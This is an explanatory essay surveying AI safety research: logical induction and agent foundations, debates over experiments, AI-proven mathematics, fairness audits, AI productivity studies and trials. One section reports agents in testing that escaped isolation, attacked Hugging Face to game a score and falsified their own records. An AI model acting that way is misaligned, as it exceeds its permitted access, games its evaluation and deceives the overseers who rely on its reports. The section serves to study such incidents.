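Logical uncertainty is the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Agents face it constantly because they never have time to work out everything that follows from what they know.

The last problem is trust in a more capable successor. An agent that builds a smarter machine, or rewites itself, cannot check each of the successor's future decisions, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If the agent acts only on what it can prove, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Formally, it must prove □P → P for every statement P, where □P means that the successor can prove P. But if both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that an agent that could prove this for every P could also prove every P, including the false ones. Such an agent can therefore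 fully trust only a successor with a weaker proof system than its own, which conflicts with the goal of building a more capable one.

### Logical induction

The best-known result in the field concerns logical uncertainty and also bears on trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with why ordinary probability theory cannot handle this kind of uncertainty. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In classical logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, it must already know every digit of π. I. J. Good, who later warned of an intelligence explosion, had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

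Several people had since proposed ways to relax the rules, but nobody knew what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties a good reasoner might have. They looked for a single definition that would imply as many of them as possible, and found one that describes a stock market.

#### The market and its traders

A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the market sets a price for each statement, and a price of 75 cents expresses 75% confidence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

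Each trader is a computer program that, on day n, submits a strategy specifying how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader must compute this strategy in time polynomial in n, which allows n² or n³ steps but not 2ⁿ. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

Most shares will not have paid out on any given day, so the definition needs a way to value them. It considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems published so far. Each such assignment, W, gives a value to everything the trader has bought and sold up to day n:

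W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all permitted assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader can then gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

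Suppose, for instance, that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 100, then on day 99 the trader could still lose the $49.50 it has spent. On day 100 its shares are worth $100 and have cost $50, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep that price.

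Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two statements holds, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. One share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true. Trades like this make the prices of related statements consistent with one another.

The criterion resembles an older argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person's odds should never let a bookmaker win money for certain. But a bookmaker can do this just by knowing a logical fact that the other person does not. The criterion limits the traders to efficient strategies, so a computer can meet it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the same criterion more briefly and calls it a partial solution.

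#### The price of a distant digit of π

A market might trade a series of claims that some digit of π is a 7, each paying $1 if true. Each digit is so much further out than the last that nobody can calculate it by the day its claim comes up for trade. If the market prices these claims at 15 cents, a trader that sells ten of them collects $1.50. About one in ten digits will turn out to be a 7, so the trader eventually pays out about $1 and keeps 50 cents. If the price is 6 cents, a trader can buy ten claims for 60 cents and expect $1 back. The trader must limit how many unsettled claims it holds to keep its possible losses bounded, but it can still go on making money forever. It has nothing to exploit only if the price converges to 10 cents.

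This assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely to be 7s. If there were one, some trader would use it, and prices would come to reflect it. Once the prover reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim that it is a 7 moves to $0 or $1.

Prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves the claim for a single input, but this takes longer as the inputs grow. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the day-n price of the claim about input n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program would take until long after day n to finish. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had turned out to be correct.

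#### Why such a market can exist

A market can trade in statements about its own prices without paradox if traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. Suppose a statement means "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it at 40 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 60 cents, when it is false. If they could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Because their orders change continuously, there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. If such statements mention 80 cents instead, their prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

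The same idea yields an algorithm that admits one trader a day from a list of all the efficient traders, limits their budgets and adds up their orders to form a single combined trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but the chosen prices prevent that.

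#### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm so that a computer can run it and no efficient trader can exploit it. These are two of their 17 properties, and they proved that ten more follow. For example, the price of every statement eventually settles, because a price that kept swinging forever would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability. Among claims priced at 80 cents, about 80% prove true, provided that the proportion settles.

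The result on trust is roughly that, given that a statement's price at some later date will be above p, today's market assigns the statement a probability of at least about p. In this sense the market trusts its own future prices, and it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it uses approximate probabilities instead of proofs. This trust sensibly does not extend to statements designed to be false whenever the later price is high. The "successor" here, however, is the same market after more days of calculation. The theorem covers its beliefs about mathematics, but not a successor that another process has trained or one that pursues different goals.

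### What the theorem does not give

Three of the other five properties are definitely missing. The first is that confidence in a claim about all numbers should approach certainty as more examples check out. No computable method can have this property and also be fully consistent in the limit. The other two are efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. For example, a user who needs an answer about Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow cannot direct the algorithm to work on it today.

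Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It runs extremely slowly, and they prove that no formula can give, for every theorem and every level of confidence, a day by which the market will have permanently reached that confidence. Such a formula would let a computer decide whether any statement is provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s no program can do in general. The computer would search for a proof while checking whether the price had missed one of the formula's deadlines. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement with no proof stays below some level short of $1.

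The guarantees also hold only in the long run. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion. No finite record of a system's answers could therefore show that the system is not a logical inductor, so an experimenter cannot test the criterion directly on a real machine.

The theorem also makes no claim about neural networks. A trained language model does not consult a list of all efficient traders, and its outputs don't have to be safe from exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for an indirect benefit. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, but practical methods that combine many predictors follow the same basic plan. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying something similar with logical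 induction, using very simple traders in a limited area of reasoning and approximate methods to find the prices, but they wrote that whether this would work was an empirical question.

The result helps least with decisions. To handle the five-and-ten problem or Newcomb's problem, an agent must reason sensibly about what would follow from something logically impossible. Mathematicians did this before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, when they could say what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers before a proof appears, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. Once its probabilities have settled, the impossible case has probability zero, so conditional probabilities no longer give an answer.

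### Whether experiments are beside the point

Supporters of agent foundations sometimes argue that asking for experiments at all is a mistake. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his working day as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He says he has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

His first reason is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be fatally dangerous. He also thinks present AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. His second reason is that researchers already have the relevant facts. They know the rules of computation and the learning algorithms but do not understand their consequences. Chemists, by contrast, could not have worked out the laws of matter by reasoning alone, because too many sets of laws would have fit everyday experience.

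Altair's main precedent is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which did not depend on experiments. People also designed general-purpose programming languages before general-purpose computers existed, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Altair accepts that some experience is necessary, and doubts that Archimedes could have invented computability theory. But he thinks people who have lived among agents for decades have enough experience. He thinks researchers in other branches of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, because they are working on different questions.

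The precedent shows that a theory can come before the machine, but not that agency has a clean mathematical definition as computation does. In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, an anonymous critic suggested that computation might be exceptional in this respect, since many other intuitive ideas have never received such a definition. The critic also pointed out that, even in computer science, a proof that an algorithm is efficient may mean little in practice if the constants in its running time are enormous.

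The same critic argued that success stories about pure thought suffer from selection bias. People retell Einstein's confidence in general relativity because he turned out to be right, and they forget the many elegant theories that described nothing real. The commenter aysja replied with a longer list of successes, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures ignores how much the successes were worth. The critic answered that the theories on the list survived because scientists later tested them and corrected their flaws.

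These claims are compatible, because thinking from first principles can supply concepts and experiments can then show which ones apply to the world. But if agent foundations produces a theory of powerful agents whose first serious test is a powerful agent, and a mistake at that point is fatal, researchers will not be able to make corrections as Galileo's followers could.

The critic proposed testing the theories now, on people and current AI models. People are intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and researchers can query the models cheaply and as often as they like. Researchers should be able to use a theory of agency to identify which parts of the behaviour of people and models fit the description of an agent. The critic questioned why anyone would expect a theory that applies to neither to apply to the first AGI.

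Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that it concerns energies no experiment can reach. He saw the study of idealised superintelligent systems as a similar way of avoiding tests. Altair called this a misconception and said he wanted a general theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is a better answer than the one in his original post, but in giving it he abandons much of the claim that experiments are irrelevant. If the finished theory is supposed to predict how current systems behave, researchers can also check unfinished versions against those systems.

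Cole Wyeth, who questions whether people are really confused about agency, offered an example of such a check. Solomonoff's theory describes how an ideal predictor would continue a sequence produced by a random computer program. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do this fairly well without special training, and he reported that they apparently do. He also pointed to work by Peter Bloem in which training a model first on a similar task improved its later predictions of text. Wyeth described the connection as very loose. These results show that an ideal predictor that can't be computed can still lead to an experiment that might have failed, but they concern only prediction, which is one part of agency, and don't yet show anything about safety.

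Theory is also easier to judge when researchers write down its assumptions. According to *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, researchers in the field sometimes leave them unstated and work backwards from abstractions. *Logical Induction* defines every term, so this criticism doesn't describe it fairly. The criticism better fits the informal argument that comes after the theorem, that understanding an ideal reasoner will make a trained network safer.

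### "Realism about rationality"

Much of this quarrel comes from different expectations about what kind of thing intelligence is. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that tracks the debate, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He contrasted momentum, which has a simple equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write down an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, and his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to that view.

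One reply was that fitness is a poor example of something that resists mathematics, because biologists define it as an expected number of descendants and routinely use it in mathematical models. Another was that a messy subject can still have a useful theory. A complete account of how birds fly is extremely complicated, but engineers needed only a small part of it to build aircraft faster than any bird.

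Abram Demski accepted that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but denied that this mattered much. He argued that biologists needed the theory of evolution to explain the many similarities between animals, even though fitness is messy. Rohin Shah replied that a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by giving them to animals than by studying what makes animals fit.

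Shah's deeper objection was that theories of rationality will stay too imprecise to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the machine adds, because the answer is practically always right. Engineers can stack many layers of such parts, but if each layer is only roughly right, the errors carry into the layers above. He argued that real AGI systems are several layers above any theory of rationality. Demski replied that confidence in a system's safety does not have to come from accurate predictions. People in computer security seldom have an exact model of the attacker, and instead look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

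Logical induction complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that one part of good reasoning has an exact and fairly simple definition, which a thorough sceptic would not have expected. But the definition is exact only about what happens in the limit of unlimited time. The theorem provides no evidence on what Ngo later described as the core disagreement, which is how much the limiting case of very high intelligence can reveal about the AGIs people are worried about.

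Ngo now endorses a view very close to the realism he used to criticise, and thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### When AI can prove the theorems

In the March 2026 LessWrong thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist who works with David Lorell wrote that Lorell tried to hand tasks to language models about once a day. According to the theorist, the models worked best as a better search engine, finding known facts that the two had missed. Sometimes a model could combine a few such facts into a technical but conceptually simple proof. For anything new, the models were almost always useless and strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. After Anthropic released Claude Fable, Lorell wrote that the newest models were definitely better at what earlier ones had already done fairly well, but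 he was still testing whether they could do more.

Theorists in neighbouring fields were more impressed. Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI can turn a high-level sketch of an argument into a rigorous proof. With its help, they took three weeks to write a machine learning theory paper that would normally have taken months. *Even more on AI and math* describes a problem in theoretical computer science, with applications to AI, that had been open since at least 2015. The person who proposed it made only partial progress with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then got a solution from the same model. One researcher's failure with a model is therefore weak evidence of what it can do.

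Progress since then has been fast. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In August, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists results on arithmetic circuits, quantum games and the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice.

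#### Choosing the definitions

People had already stated these questions exactly, as they have some of the open questions in agent foundations. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a logical inductor's running time trades off against the speed at which its prices settle. An AI that can solve major open problems in mathematics could reasonably start on that question today. Garrabrant and colleagues also asked for a good account of reasoning about impossible cases, but nobody can yet define what a good answer would be. Altair likewise writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. For questions like these, the bottleneck is now mostly choosing the definitions.

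Fast proofs should still help people choose between definitions. Theorists wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to have many properties, and they made progress partly by learning which ones conflict. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computable method can approach beliefs that combine three of these properties, one of which is never being certain without proof. If an AI could find such conflicts within hours, theorists could discard bad definitions much sooner. They could also ask it what a new definition implies before spending a year on that definition.

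AI might learn to choose definitions as well. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July 2026. Several thought that AI would not be good at inventing new concepts and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, was sceptical of this view. He pointed out that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought the evidence so far fitted either outcome.

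Alignment has a further difficulty, because a proof checker cannot verify that a definition matches what people meant. Mathematicians can judge a new definition by the theorems it makes possible, but a definition of a trustworthy successor might lead to beautiful theorems and still describe no system that anyone will build. More theorems would not reveal the mistake, and an impressive body of work produced quickly could make it harder to notice. The critics' demand for tests on people and current models is therefore more pressing than it was when proofs took longer to produce.

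The value of a proof also depends on its purpose. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair says he uses proofs to understand how systems behave and is not trying to create a provably safe AGI. Terence Tao warned at the July congress that mathematicians are very close to seeing a major result that a computer has verified and no human can explain. Such a proof could still be valuable if engineers needed only a guarantee about a particular design, but it would do little to clear up the confusion that Demski gives as his reason for working on the subject.

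As of early December 2026, AI has produced no prominent result in alignment theory comparable to its results in mathematics. That may change quickly, since the strongest models are only months old and few people work on these questions. Altair himself does not think many more people should join them now. He writes that one additional person would do more good helping to slow AI down than working on agent foundations.

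## Studies of AI systems in use

Researchers who study deployed AI can watch what a system does and what happens to the people it affects. One common method is the audit, which tests a system against its maker's claims or a standard such as equal treatment. Another is the observational study, which follows people who use AI in their ordinary work. Both began as ways to study present effects, but they now also produce evidence about dangers that people used to discuss only in theory.

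### How an audit works

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes each step of the 2016 investigation that Julia Angwin led. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend.

An auditor first needs a place where people use the system and the results are available. The journalists chose Broward County, Florida, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored there in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial.

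The auditor then has to find out what happened to these people. The journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and compared predictions with outcomes.

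| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people who had higher scores among those who did not reoffend, was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The miss rate, the share of reoffenders who had low scores, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants, so both kinds of error favoured white defendants.

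ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on fair algorithms. Three years later, Barenstein (2019) reported a mistake in the data that other researchers seem to have missed, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. A two-year reoffending rate should include only people whose records cover two years. The journalists applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend, so they included 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake did not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it hardly affected the miss rates.

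Arrest records can be accurate and still mismeasure crime, which is what a judge wants to know about. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend compared with white defendants. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures.

### Faces and patients

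Some auditors have no records to request and can only test the product. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs of their faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection of photographs that researchers were using to test such systems and 86.2% of another, so a system could do badly on darker skin and still have a good average. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection balanced by gender and skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and reported errors separately for each combination of the two. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

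In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether the publicity from the first audit had made a difference. Within seven months of that audit, all three companies (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++) had released updates, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50%, respectively, for the same group.

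The comparison suggests that naming companies works, because Amazon and Kairos had many of the same commercial reasons to improve but had not received the bad publicity. But nobody had measured those two companies in the first round, so they may have started from a worse position. The three audited companies also knew what kind of test to expect and could have concentrated on passing it.

The other founding audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019), examined an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used data that outside auditors rarely get, including the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records. The algorithm ranked patients by how much their treatment would probably cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But American hospitals and insurers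 spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, largely because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The auditors traced the algorithm's unfairness to the quantity it predicted, so its designers could make it fairer by choosing a better one. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that the face systems failed but could not look inside them to see why.

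*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that AI ethics grew out of studies of deployed systems such as these, whereas 94% of the AI safety papers in its sample rely on automated metrics.

### A theorem from the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS was harder to fix. Northpointe replied to ProPublica that its scores were fair because Black and white defendants with higher scores reoffended at similar rates, 63% and 59% respectively. Northpointe wanted this share, called precision or positive predictive value (PPV), to be equal across groups, while ProPublica had looked for equal error rates.

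Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool generally cannot have both. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, and let FNR be the miss rate. As a share of the whole group, the reoffenders whom the tool correctly flags are p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

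FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 who do not, or about 13%. So although the PPV and miss rate are the same in both groups, people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

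If a court also required a false positive rate of 13% in the first group, and the PPV stayed at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders.

In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same PPV and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 27% for white defendants. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. Barenstein's correction changes the inputs, but the formula holds for any inputs.

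Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- In each group, about 60% of the people who get a score of 60% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

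All three conditions can hold at once only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A tool can nearly meet all three only if one of those two cases is nearly true. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so a court would face the same conflict if it replaced the software with a person.

Chouldechova's theoretical result came out of near-term research. Like some results in agent foundations, it is a proof that certain desirable properties conflict. It is much easier to apply than the logical inductor criterion, because an investigator can count every quantity in the formula.

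The theorem cannot settle which kind of fairness a court should prefer. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, but she shows how to calculate how a choice would affect people. Suppose a high score adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average added time would be longer for Black defendants than for white defendants by ten months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, which is about two months with ProPublica's figures.

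### How AI changes programmers' work

Two studies published in 2026 examine how programmers' output changes when they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that gave them unlimited access to AI coding tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

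Many other things could have changed in that time. He and his colleagues used the company's logs to find the month in which each developer started using AI. They then compared the change in that developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same, a method called difference-in-differences. If everyone had started splitting their work into smaller pull requests in the same month, the increase would appear in both groups and cancel out.

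On this comparison, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times its former level at the amount of use typical of April 2026. The rest of the company's increase occurred among users and non-users of AI at the same time, and some of it may also have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that they cannot narrow the range with their data.

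The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not gaming the target by splitting up their work. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though this measure would miss slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

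This is a real case of the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. People at this company could in principle have checked every change, but they checked a smaller share as AI increased the number of changes.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers from the same period would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

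Developers who used AI to complete lines as they typed made 40% more commits (saved batches of changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. Developers using all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but later stages of the work grew much less, with only 50% more projects worked on and 30% more releases.

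Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks where people still have to do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. A simplified model with only one stage shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, with equal weights:

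output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding human work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data do not show whether this is because many of the new apps are poor or because people need time to find them.

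These findings matter for AGI forecasts as well as for employers. If AI research has bottlenecks like those in software development, anyone who counted code to measure how much AI speeds up the research would greatly overestimate the effect. The bottlenecks might also ease as AI does more of the reviewing, as it had already begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

### The Hugging Face break-in

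In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

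In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had to illustrate reward hacking with an imaginary robot, but the METR investigators could read what real systems wrote while trying to cheat on a test.

The incident also bears on Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking. He is somewhat reassured by how well language models understand what people want, but these agents understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most of those active at the time joined in anyway. They sought passwords and access to other computers to help them get a better score, which is what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, at least in these agents. METR reported nothing on the scale of his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

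#### What the investigators could establish

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether anything was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

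The investigators could not read all this in six days, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysis was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

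The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The investigators could not run the main model involved. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

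The role of training matters especially for future systems. Better tests would prevent much of the problem if the flawed test was the main cause, but if training had taught the models to pursue a score by any means, the behaviour could return in quite different situations. METR established that impossible tasks contributed, but it could not say how much was due to training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate how the motives behind the worst of them arose.

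### Criticisms of studying systems in use

Investigators often need permission from the organisation they are investigating. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. The METR investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admitted that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Not every study needs permission. ProPublica got its data through Florida's records law, and researchers can test any product on sale.

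Causes are harder to establish than effects. The developers in both productivity studies chose when to use AI, and people who start using it may be changing how they work in other ways. He and colleagues estimate an average increase after adoption of between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. A randomised trial would better separate the effect of AI from these other changes, but it could hardly have followed a whole company for more than two years. Some decisions don't require knowing the cause. For example, a customer can reject a face system that fails on a third of darker-skinned women without knowing why it fails.

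Results can go out of date quickly. The figures in *Gender Shades* were obsolete within months, partly because companies responded to them. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before the release of today's strongest models. Some patterns last longer than individual figures. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than lines of code across two generations of coding tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while the more capable agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 741% and 20%.

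Another criticism is that technical research on fairness leaves out most of what makes a decision fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that computer scientists tend to study an algorithm apart from the people and institutions that use it. They also warn against assuming that a tool that works in one place will work in another, and against reducing fairness to a formula. With COMPAS, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant goes to jail, and even if the software's error rates were equal, the judge might follow high scores for some defendants and ignore them for others.

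This criticism weakens attempts to certify software as fair more than it weakens audits themselves. Auditors can study the judges' decisions along with the scores, and Chouldechova's calculation of sentences is a small step toward that. But auditors would need more data, and an audit still could not answer some questions, such as whether the police should use face analysis even if it were equally accurate for everyone.

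In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn argues that the many published principles for ethical AI are too vague or disputed to apply, that the industry largely ignores ethics, and that companies face no consequences for breaking the principles. This criticism applies to any study that ends with general advice to developers. It applies less to audits, which Munn recommends as one alternative, because an audit makes a specific claim about a product and someone can check later whether the product has changed.

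Auditors cannot force anyone to act on their findings. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii updated their products after a university study embarrassed them, but a company that sells to a few government agencies may care much less about publicity. Findings about such a company probably won't have much effect unless a regulator, a court or a large customer backs them.

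## Controlled experiments on people and on AI models

The programmers in the observational studies chose when to start using AI. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who uses it. If the groups are large enough, they will be nearly alike in every other respect, including ones nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference in results must come from the AI. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on AI models by giving copies of one model different training or different messages. Many do so hoping to learn about later, stronger models.

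### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

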